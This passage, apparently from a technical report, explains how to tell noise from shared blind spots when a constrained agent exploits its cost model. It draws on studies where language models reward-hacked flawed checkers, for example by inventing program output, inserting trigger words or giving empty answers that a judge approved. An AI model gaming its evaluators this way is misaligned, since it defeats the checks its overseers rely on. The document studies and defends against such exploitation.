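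Reinforcement learning can also miss a pocket that sampling finds, if no series of gradual improvements leads to it. The engineer should therefore run both sweeps, and extend the training sweep past the number of steps planned for the deployed agent.

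## What do experiments with deliberately planted errors show?

When an agent breaks its cost limit in practice, nobody knows beforehand which kind of error is responsible, so it is hard to tell whether a diagnostic test gave the right answer. Engineers can avoid this problem by planting a known error in the model that scores the agent, then checking whether the agent exploits it and whether the tests identify it.

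Most such experiments train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker assigns a reward of 1 to those it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A checker that accepts a wrong answer resembles a cost model that rates an unsafe step as safe, and one that rejects a correct answer resembles a cost model that rates a safe step as unsafe. The comparison is imperfect because the checker supplies the whole reward, whereas a constrained agent pursues a separate reward and uses predicted cost only to stay within a limit.

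### Random flips and learnable triggers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on arithmetic problems such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756". The researchers could compute every correct answer, so they could corrupt the checker and still measure true accuracy. Random errors flipped the checker's verdict with a fixed probability, regardless of the answer. Systematic errors depended on a trigger, a feature of the answer that the model could learn to produce, such as a particular word.

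| Fault planted in the checker | Accuracy after training, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy after training, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

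Before training, the two models answered 20.6 and 16.2 per cent of the questions correctly. With the "python" fault, they learned to write program code and then invent its output, while with the "Certainly" fault they opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Their accuracy levelled off because training compares answers with one another, which teaches the models little once the checker accepts nearly all of them. The same pattern appeared in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

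The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. In another experiment, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. The one-sided range probably pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

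Some systematic errors did little harm. When the checker accepted any answer of a certain length, the models had difficulty exploiting the fault, which in most settings only slowed training. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both models then kept improving. An overcautious cost model might similarly lead a car to drive oddly without making it dangerous.

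### A trigger's advantage and initial frequency

To explain why "python" was so much worse than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether answers that contain the trigger tend to be better or worse than other answers to the same question. For a trigger $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i) ,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing $t$. The advantage $A^*(y_i)$ is an answer's true reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of 0.58 on that question.

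The researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase, they trained a model with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. They describe four of these runs in detail. The product in the fourth column is this report's addition.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
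|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. This makes sense because frequency determines how often training can reward the trigger, and the advantage indicates what else gets rewarded with it. However, Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, and the product doesn't measure harm on a single scale. The product correctly separates the two phrases with negative advantages, one of which caused collapse while the other did almost nothing. But the two phrases with positive advantages also did harm, making accuracy level off at around 0.7.

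Frequency matters because a model can't learn to exploit a trigger it never produces. Another model in the study never wrote "python", so it trained normally with that fault in place. The preferences that Wang and colleagues planted in a judge fit the same pattern. Models never exploited two of them and, according to Gupta and Joshi, took longer to exploit the ones less closely tied to the task.

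Whether models exploit a trigger also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" made the checker accept wrong answers only half the time, the models did not exploit it and trained almost normally. When it worked 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower, and the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50 per cent to a conditional advantage that was too low. This can't be right, because conditional advantage depends only on the true reward, not on how often the trigger works.

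The difference in payoffs is a better explanation. When the trigger works half the time, answers containing code earn 0.5 on average if they are always wrong, while a model that has learned the arithmetic earns about 0.86. This explains why exploitation wouldn't last, but not why it never started, since doing the arithmetic earned only about 0.2 at the beginning.

For a constrained agent, a positive or neutral advantage may offer less protection. Suppose a car's cost model rates every step as safe while the hazard lights are on. Switching on the lights is harmless, like saying "Certainly". But the car still earns reward for speed, and with a predicted cost of zero, the constraint no longer limits how fast it drives. Its true cost would probably keep rising, whereas the language models only stopped improving.

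### When random errors cause collapse

Write $\rho^+$ for the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ for the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, the formula used earlier for labellers' mistakes applies, and an answer with a true reward of $r^*$ (0 or 1) receives on average

$$\rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- .$$

Comparing answers to the same question removes the constant $\rho^+$. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by $J$, which weakens it but leaves its direction unchanged as long as $J$ is positive. If the checker flips 40 per cent of its verdicts, $J$ is 0.2, and correct answers still receive an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for wrong ones.

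Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, compared with 75.85 per cent when no rewards were flipped. At a flip rate of 50 per cent, $J$ is zero and the model didn't learn. Theory predicts collapse if $J$ is negative, because wrong answers then receive more reward than correct ones.

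Collapse can also occur when $J$ is positive. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30 per cent, even though $J$ was 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random flips reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model.

Familiar test problems can also make a model look more tolerant of random rewards than it is. In earlier work, completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this mainly to the model having already seen the problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model's training became unstable with random rewards, and its performance collapsed quickly with inverted rewards.

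A collapse in true performance doesn't by itself prove exploitation, but the measured reward helps to distinguish exploitation from other causes. If the checker flips 30 per cent of its verdicts and accuracy falls from 50 per cent to zero, the average measured reward should fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Under exploitation, measured reward rises while accuracy falls.

This tolerance of random errors carries over only partly to a constrained agent, for two reasons. First, the agent's limit applies to the absolute level of predicted cost. If a cost model misses a random 20 per cent of unsafe steps and raises no false alarms, predicted cost is 0.8 times true cost, so an agent held at a predicted cost of 25 has a true cost of 31.25. Errors that would only slow a language model's training can therefore make a constrained agent violate its limit. The violation should stay the same size, though. If true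 cost keeps rising while predicted cost stays at 25, the cost model must have started missing a larger share of unsafe steps.

The checker also draws a new random error for every answer, whereas the noise in a trained cost model is fixed, so an agent can learn to exploit it. Random errors that are redrawn each time would therefore be a poor imitation of that noise in a positive control.

### Recurring behaviour across training runs

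If training reliably finds a particular error, independent runs should converge on it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a small language model ten times on MATH problems and ten times on simpler school maths, with the same 30-billion-parameter judge each time. They hadn't planted any faults in the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten school maths runs collapsed. Across both datasets, 88 per cent of the wrongly approved answers were empty.

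The pooled figure needs some care because a few runs must have contributed most of the wrongly approved answers on MATH. The average run had 655, but Gupta and Joshi give a median of only 168. A recurring behaviour should appear in separate runs, and an engineer can check this by repeatedly drawing one violation from each of two runs and counting how often the two are of the same kind. They would match at least 77 per cent of the time if one behaviour made up 88 per cent of violations in every run, but only 10 per cent of the time if ten kinds of violation were equally common.

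Concentration shows that the agent exploits a repeatable error, but not whether other models share that error. All 20 runs used the same judge, so an accidental quirk of that judge would have produced the same pattern. When Li and colleagues used a different verifier, all five runs collapsed for another reason. This verifier generated an answer itself when it scored an unfinished solution, then approved it. This suggests that approval of empty answers was specific to the first judge, although the second was built differently and so wasn't a true replica. Comparing constrained agents trained against different replicas of the cost model, ideally several agents per replica, would help distinguish a quirk of one replica from an error they share.

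Runs may agree more closely if the starting model already exploits the error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) began reinforcement learning with models that already gave many wrong answers the verifier accepted. In one setting, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The same changes occurred in all five runs.

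A single run can easily miss an exploitable error. If 30 per cent of runs exploit it, an engineer needs nine runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The result of five collapses in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from 19 to 81 per cent.

The training set-up also affects the rate. When Li and colleagues trained a larger language model with the original judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrongly approved answers, all below their threshold for collapse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted an exploitable reward and compared three training algorithms. With a 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO led to much less exploitation than the other two, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, one of the others did about as well. A positive control should therefore use the same algorithm and agent size as the system under investigation.

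### Removing a suspected trigger

In the reverse experiment, the engineer removes a suspected trigger from a trained agent's output, changes nothing else, and scores the output again. If the trigger had made the cost model score the output too favorably, the score should get worse.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, did this with a process reward model, which rates the individual steps of a written solution. They trained a language model on competition maths using these ratings as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4 per cent. The researchers then had the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

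| Solutions scored | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style. However, rephrasing might lower the score of any solution, and the estimate does not include a comparison with rephrased solutions from the untrained model. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered scores by an average of only 0.02, but that test used a larger version of the reward model than the training experiment did. If the untrained model's solutions had also lost 0.02, style would account for about 38 per cent of the gain.

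Accuracy stayed close to zero, so the remaining 57 per cent isn't evidence of better reasoning. Rephrasing removes only faults that depend on wording, and the trained model's solutions may also have earned credit for being elaborate. With a second reward model, the trained model's output collapsed to a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which received the maximum reward. A rephrased version would still contain no solution and might well receive the same score.

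An engineer could apply the method to a cost model by switching off the car's hazard lights in recorded violations, leaving every position and speed unchanged. Suppose this raises predicted cost from 25 to 31, while true cost remains 34. The lights then account for 6 points of the original 9-point gap between predicted and true cost. If the same edit raises predicted cost by 1 on the initial policy's episodes, about 5 points come from what the agent learned. Scoring the edited episodes with replica classifiers would show whether the replicas respond to the lights in the same way. The method doesn't work for a trigger that is part of the danger, such as a short gap in front of a lorry, because widening the gap also lowers true cost.

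Editing recorded output tests what the scoring model responds to. Testing what the agent itself has learned requires changing its situation and letting it act again. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, used this approach on multiple-choice questions whose correct options came from real documents and whose wrong options came from a language model. A model trained on such questions could learn to recognise human writing without working out the answer. Xin trained one model on the original questions and another on a control set in which every option had been rewritten, then defined

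$$\text{artifact exploitation gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{neutralised}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{adversarial}} .$$

The neutralised test contained only rewritten options, while the adversarial test restored the original text of one wrong option. If training on the original questions had taught the first model to rely on text style, the gap between its results on the two tests should have been larger than the control model's. The gap was 0.021 for the first model and 0.027 for the control, so Xin found no sign of exploitation.

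This is weak evidence that the models would never exploit the difference. Each model was trained only once, for 60 steps. They scored 21.2 and 23.3 per cent on the neutralised test, where guessing would give 25 per cent. With 900 test questions, the sampling error in each gap is probably around 0.02. The restored wrong option was also machine-written, so it isn't obvious why a model that favoured human-written options would choose it.

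The comparison between two trained agents is still worth copying. Suppose an engineer suspects that a car has learned to tailgate ambulances because its cost model misses the danger. The engineer trains one agent with that cost model and another with a corrected one, then runs both through the same scenes, first with an ambulance and then with an ordinary van in its place. If the ambulance raises the first agent's true cost by 7 and the second agent's by 1, the difference of 6 estimates the harm the faulty cost model caused. The second agent is needed because an ambulance can make a scene more dangerous even for a car that isn't exploiting anything.

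### Planting two errors in a cost classifier

A positive control for the diagnosis needs one error that only the driver classifier makes and one that all the replicas share. An engineer could plant them as follows:

1. Train the driver classifier and several replicas on separate samples without planting anything, then train agents against the driver classifier. These runs show what happens without a planted error.
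2. To imitate noise, divide the unsafe steps into small groups by speed, gap and lane. For each classifier separately, choose 5 per cent of the groups at random and relabel them as safe in its training data.
3. To imitate a blind spot, choose a feature that the car can produce, such as hazard lights. Relabel unsafe steps with that feature as safe in the training data of every classifier, so that the error also covers about 5 per cent of unsafe steps.
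4. Check on held-out steps that each classifier has learned its planted error. A network may ignore a few scattered wrong labels, in which case the engineer can lower its predictions directly.
5. Train several agents against each version of the driver classifier. Someone who doesn't know which error is present then runs the tests, using correct labels for true cost.

If both errors are equally common in the recorded data, differences in the results come from the structure of the error, not its initial rate. The relabelled groups also have to stay the same throughout training, as real noise does.

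Suppose an agent trained in each condition has a predicted cost of 25 and a true cost of 34, entirely because of the planted error. The tests should then give different results:

| Test | Planted noise | Planted blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from replica classifiers | About 34 | About 25 |
| Agents trained against different classifiers | Mostly different violations | The same violation |
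| Removing the trigger and scoring again with the driver classifier | Predicted cost rises | Predicted cost rises |

The replicas won't separate the two cases perfectly. Each replica has a 5 per cent chance of sharing any particular random error, so there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one of four does. The last row is a check on the removal test, which should identify the trigger in both conditions but can't distinguish the conditions using the driver classifier alone.

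If an agent never exploits the planted error, the control hasn't tested the diagnosis. The engineer should choose triggers that the initial policy already produces fairly often, and try several frequencies. If the agent exploits the error and a test doesn't detect it, the test needs improvement. For example, if replicas reproduce the driver classifier's planted noise, they probably share too much of its training data.

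Passing these controls shows that the tests can detect errors like the planted ones, but natural errors are likely to be messier. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers may have several faults that interact. In one experiment, they combined a checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" with a rule that rejected all answers in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and rarely used "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed. OLMo3-7B collapsed completely, although its accuracy had only levelled off with the "Certainly" fault alone. After testing each planted error separately, the engineer should therefore plant both in the same cost classifier and repeat the tests.

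## How are the tests read together, and when do they conflict?

No single test separates noise from a blind spot, because each result can have another cause. Two hypothetical self-driving cars, A and B, show how the tests work together. They learned on different roads, but both have a cost limit of 25, a predicted cost of 25 and a true cost of 34. The engineer labels 400 new episodes for each car. In both cases, the gap between true and predicted cost averages 9, with a standard deviation of 12.6 across episodes, so the 95 per cent interval for the average is 7.8 to 10.2.

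### Two agents with the same cost gap

The gap shows that the cost model underestimates danger, but not why. In the earlier noise example, picking the most rewarding of 100 plans produced an average gap of 8.6 without any shared error. A blind spot that hides nine unsafe steps per episode would produce a gap of 9. To rule out noise using only the gap, the engineer would need to know how many independent candidates the training was equivalent to, which nobody knows for a trained agent.

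Training logs can't replace measurements of true cost. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a similar limit for language models trained against an answer checker. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. A monitor that reads only these records will therefore flag a problem equally often in both cases. The same reasoning applies to a constrained agent if its training uses reward and predicted cost but never true cost.

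The engineer trains 25 replica classifiers on fresh samples. Their scores have a standard deviation of 5, so their mean has a standard error of 1. They agree with the driver classifier on recorded drives. On agent A's episodes they average 33, which is close to the 34 expected from pure noise and eight standard errors above the 25 expected from a pure blind spot, so about 8 of the 9 points are specific to A's driver classifier. On agent B's episodes the replicas average 26, so about 8 points look like shared error. That error could come from unfamiliar states, a missing input, faulty training labels or mistakes in the true-cost labels.

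For agent A, 14 per cent of the missed unsafe steps lie outside the training support, compared with 12 per cent of the compliant steps, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the misses. For agent B, the figures are 90 and 9 per cent. Eight of its nine missed steps in an average episode occur while the car is using the hard shoulder of a motorway to pass traffic. The drivers in the labelled data never did this, so all the classifiers probably extrapolate wrongly to it.

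Anyone who searches long enough will find some cluster of violations. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups in which a model's performance has dropped, and before the search begins, an expert must choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter. The engineer can also look for clusters in half the episodes and measure them in the other half.

Finally, the engineer trains several agents of each type for 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 updates. Predicted cost settles at 25 every time. The true cost of the A agents is 28, 31, 33 and 34, so each doubling adds less than the one before. The true cost of the B agents is 26, 26, 27 and 34. The jump suggests that the B agents learned to use the hard shoulder somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 updates. An agent that began to exploit a chance error in the driver classifier on every drive could show the same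 jump, but the replicas make this unlikely.

Agent A needs an average of several cost models, and agent B needs labelled examples of hard-shoulder driving.

### What can imitate each result

| Test | Noise predicts | A blind spot predicts | What can imitate the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost gap on recorded drives and on the agent's episodes | Small on the drives, larger on the episodes | Usually the same | Labellers who judge the agent more strictly can create a gap. |
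| Gap during training, with predicted cost at the limit | Growth that slows down | A steady gap, gradual growth or a jump | A chance error that the agent starts to repeat looks like a blind spot. A slowly growing blind spot looks like noise. |
| Replica scores | Close to true cost | Close to the driver classifier's score | Replicas that are stricter about everything imitate noise. Replicas that share training data, or faulty labels of true cost, imitate a blind spot. |
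| Training support | Violating states about as familiar as compliant ones | Violating states far from the data, or familiar ones if an input is missing | Sparse data increase noise far from the training states. A missing input makes a blind spot look like noise. |
| Larger search for reward at a fixed predicted cost | True cost rises by shrinking amounts | True cost accelerates or jumps | Heavy-tailed noise can accelerate. A search too small to reach a blind spot looks like noise. |
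| New agents trained against different classifiers | Different violations | The same violation | A habit of the shared initial policy imitates a blind spot. A blind spot that only some runs find imitates noise. |
| Removing a suspected trigger | Only the driver classifier's prediction rises | The replicas' predictions rise too | An edit that makes any episode look more dangerous imitates a blind spot. |

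### A cluster that only the driver classifier misses

Suppose an agent's violations form one tight cluster, which suggests a blind spot, but 23 of 25 replicas flag them, which suggests noise. The replica result should determine whether the error is shared, because noise is by definition the error that changes with retraining. The cluster then suggests that the agent has concentrated on one of its driver classifier's chance errors.

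This combination is plausible. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a trained language model as highly tuned to the reward model used to train it. Selection alone can have a similar effect. On two of their tasks, reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 candidate answers more than half the time. Beigi and colleagues found that exploitation appeared in a growing group of answers while the rest changed much less. This group reached 26 per cent of answers for flattery, 40 per cent for excessive length and 42 per cent for cheating on programming tests.

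Training agents against the replicas can confirm this explanation if the cluster disappears in several runs. The comparison with the initial policy still matters, because a plan chosen once by luck and then driven every day would also produce a cluster.

### Shared errors in familiar traffic

Replicas may agree with the driver classifier about violations in ordinary traffic. Suppose the cost model's inputs don't show whether a vehicle is an ambulance, and that driving close behind the vehicle in front is unsafe only when that vehicle is an ambulance. If 4 per cent of such scenes in the recorded drives involve an ambulance, a predicted cost of 0.04 is correct on average, and every replica will learn it. If the agent then seeks out ambulances until they appear in 60 per cent of these scenes, the classifiers will underestimate the cost by 0.56 per step, although their inputs look the same as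 before.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to measure how much of a drop in a model's performance comes from each of three causes: more of the familiar but difficult cases, a changed relationship between features and outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. In one example, a model that predicted employment with 70 per cent accuracy in West Virginia was only 61 per cent accurate in Maryland. This could be because people with the same recorded characteristics are less likely to have a job in Maryland, or because Maryland has more people of a kind rarely seen in West Virginia.

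To isolate a changed relationship, they compare the two populations on cases common to both, using the density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} .$$

For a car, $p$ is the density of the recorded steps and $q$ is the density of the agent's steps. The engineer trains an auxiliary classifier on equal numbers of each to predict whether a step came from the recorded drives or the agent. Each step is weighted by the estimated probability that it came from the other source. The engineer then subtracts the weighted average cost gap of the recorded steps from that of the agent's steps. In the ambulance scenes, the difference is 0.56.

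This comparison can distinguish a missing input from faulty training labels. If the original labellers had wrongly marked a familiar manoeuvre as safe, trusted labels would show the same gap in the recorded drives as in the agent's episodes, so the difference would be close to zero. A missing input produces a difference when the agent changes how often the hidden danger occurs. Labelling the two sets of steps by different standards could also produce a difference, so the same people should label both without knowing which set each step came from.

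### Label mistakes that look like a blind spot

Agent B's results could also come from poor labels of true cost. If the labellers were the error-prone ones described earlier, who miss 10 per cent of unsafe steps and wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe ones, a labelled total of 34 would correspond to a true cost of $(34-10)/0.89 \approx 27$. The replicas average 26, so their shared error would be 1 point rather than 8. More replica scores can't show which explanation is right because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, label noise looks exactly like an error that all the replicas share.

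The location of the violations is more informative. Random mistakes would scatter about ten false flags across an episode's 1,000 steps, whereas most of B's missed steps occur on the hard shoulder. A second labeller would provide a direct check, because if the two labellers make mistakes independently, both will wrongly flag the same safe step only about once in ten episodes.

Neither check detects a misconception that the labellers share. If they are told to label all driving on the hard shoulder unsafe, they will do so even where road signs permit it, and these mistakes will form a cluster. A simulator's record of near-collisions could reveal them.

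### A reversal that the replicas don't share

Suppose an engineer selects plans with low predicted cost and finds that true cost falls and then rises as the number of candidates grows. This suggests a blind spot, but the replicas flag most of the dangerous plans. Heavy-tailed noise can explain both results. Kwa and colleagues proved that such noise can cancel the benefit of strong selection.

Replica scores can identify this noise even though the curve can't. If each classifier greatly underestimates a random one in 1,000 plans, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 25 replicas shares a given error with the driver classifier is about 2.5 per cent.

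Checking the tails directly is harder. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that predicted rewards can have light tails even when true value and error both have heavy ones, though they consider this unusual. An engineer with labelled plans can examine the errors, but a random sample of 500 plans has a 61 per cent chance of missing an error that occurs in one plan in 1,000. Bounding the errors doesn't rule out a reversal either. If a plan has 1,000 steps that each cost between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1,000, so the theorem about extreme selection doesn't strictly apply. True cost can still rise over the range of budgets an engineer would use.

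### Which tests to run first

The order below goes roughly from cheap to expensive, though prices depend on the task.

1. **Label a few hundred episodes from the frozen agent, plus some recorded drives and some episodes from the initial policy.** This rules out violations that have nothing to do with the cost model and shows which habits existed before training. The engineer should choose the episodes at random. Labelling only those on which replicas disagree would leave shared errors hidden.
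2. **Compare the violating states with the training data.** This costs very little once the labels exist. It can rule out unfamiliarity as the main explanation, but it can't rule out noise or a blind spot.
3. **Score the episodes with replica classifiers.** The main expense is fresh training data, and no agent needs retraining. Reliable replicas and labels can rule out a gap that is entirely noise or entirely shared error.
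4. **Sample plans and vary the number of candidates.** The engineer has to label the winners at each budget. Accelerating true cost counts against simple noise, whereas a smooth curve rules out only those blind spots that the sample was large enough to find.
5. **Train new agents.** The engineer can vary the training time, the driver classifier or both. This is usually the most expensive step, but it is the only one that shows what training does when the classifier changes. Planting known errors, to check that the other tests would detect them, also belongs here.

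For agent A, the engineer could stop after step 3, retrain the agent against an average of several models, and repeat step 1. For agent B, the engineer can already tell from the first three steps which drives to collect.

A lower true cost after the repair doesn't prove that the agent has dropped the behaviour that exploited the flaw. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker once every ten steps was mostly enough to repair training that had levelled off. In most cases, though, the models kept producing the trigger phrase and combined it with correct reasoning. Preventing a complete collapse required using the correct checker every second step.

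### Reporting a mixed diagnosis

Most agents will probably fall between A and B. In the earlier case, the driver classifier predicts 25, the replicas average 29 and the true cost is 34. The cost gap $G$ is the true cost minus the driver classifier's prediction, or 9. The replicas' average exceeds that prediction by $X = 4$, so $X/G$, or about 44 per cent of the gap, is specific to the driver classifier. The replicas share the other 56 per cent.

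Both quantities are uncertain. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(X)^2 + \left(\frac{X}{G}\right)^2 \mathrm{SE}(G)^2} .$$

With 25 replicas and 400 labelled episodes, as for agents A and B, $\mathrm{SE}(X)$ is about 1 and $\mathrm{SE}(G)$ about 0.63. The 95 per cent interval runs from 22 to 67 per cent for the driver classifier's own share, and from 33 to 78 per cent for the shared part. With only four replicas, the first interval would run from −10 to 99 per cent, too wide to support any diagnosis. When the same episodes supply both $X$ and $G$, their errors are not independent, so it is safer to resample whole episodes and whole replicas and recalculate the share each time.

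The report should give points as well as percentages, because shares become unstable when the gap is small. It should also show how the result depends on the labels. If the labellers wrongly flag 0.2 per cent of safe steps, the true cost is about 32, and the driver classifier's own share rises from 44 to 57 per cent. The interval above doesn't include this uncertainty. The method of Cai and colleagues can then divide the gap by cause, with a confidence interval for each part. Its three parts don't correspond to noise and shared error, so the report should present both divisions together.

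Missed unsafe steps and false alarms offset each other in the gap, so the report should also count them separately, as Gupta and Joshi recommend for the two kinds of error in answer checkers.

### When to call the exploitation targeted

If an agent learns to produce the conditions under which its cost model errs, that counts as targeted exploitation, whether or not the agent intends it. Gupta and Joshi similarly call a checker's error exploitable when a model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

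*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows how ordinary training can do this. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the logarithm of each group's probability. Under idealised continuous training, $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0 .$$

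The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted ones. The second grows with $q$, so exploitation can reinforce itself. In the simplest case, with one answer of each type and a separate adjustable score for each, the first term is −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the wrong share grows only if it already exceeds one half. When answers share parameters, it can grow from a much smaller share. In a constrained agent, the extra reward for dangerous manoeuvres further favours this growth.

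A rising rate of missed violations is weak evidence of targeting, because an agent's episodes could become harder to judge without the agent searching for the classifier's errors. In a setting without reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi describe a checker whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers became stronger.

We could say that agent B exploits the classifier's error if further tests showed that hard-shoulder driving is much more common than under the initial policy and that agents trained with a corrected cost model do not learn it. These results would show that the error caused the behaviour, but not that the agent internally represents the classifier or its mistakes. Agent A's violations are spread through ordinary traffic, so "selection of chance errors" describes them better, unless new episodes show the car returning to the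 same few manoeuvres.
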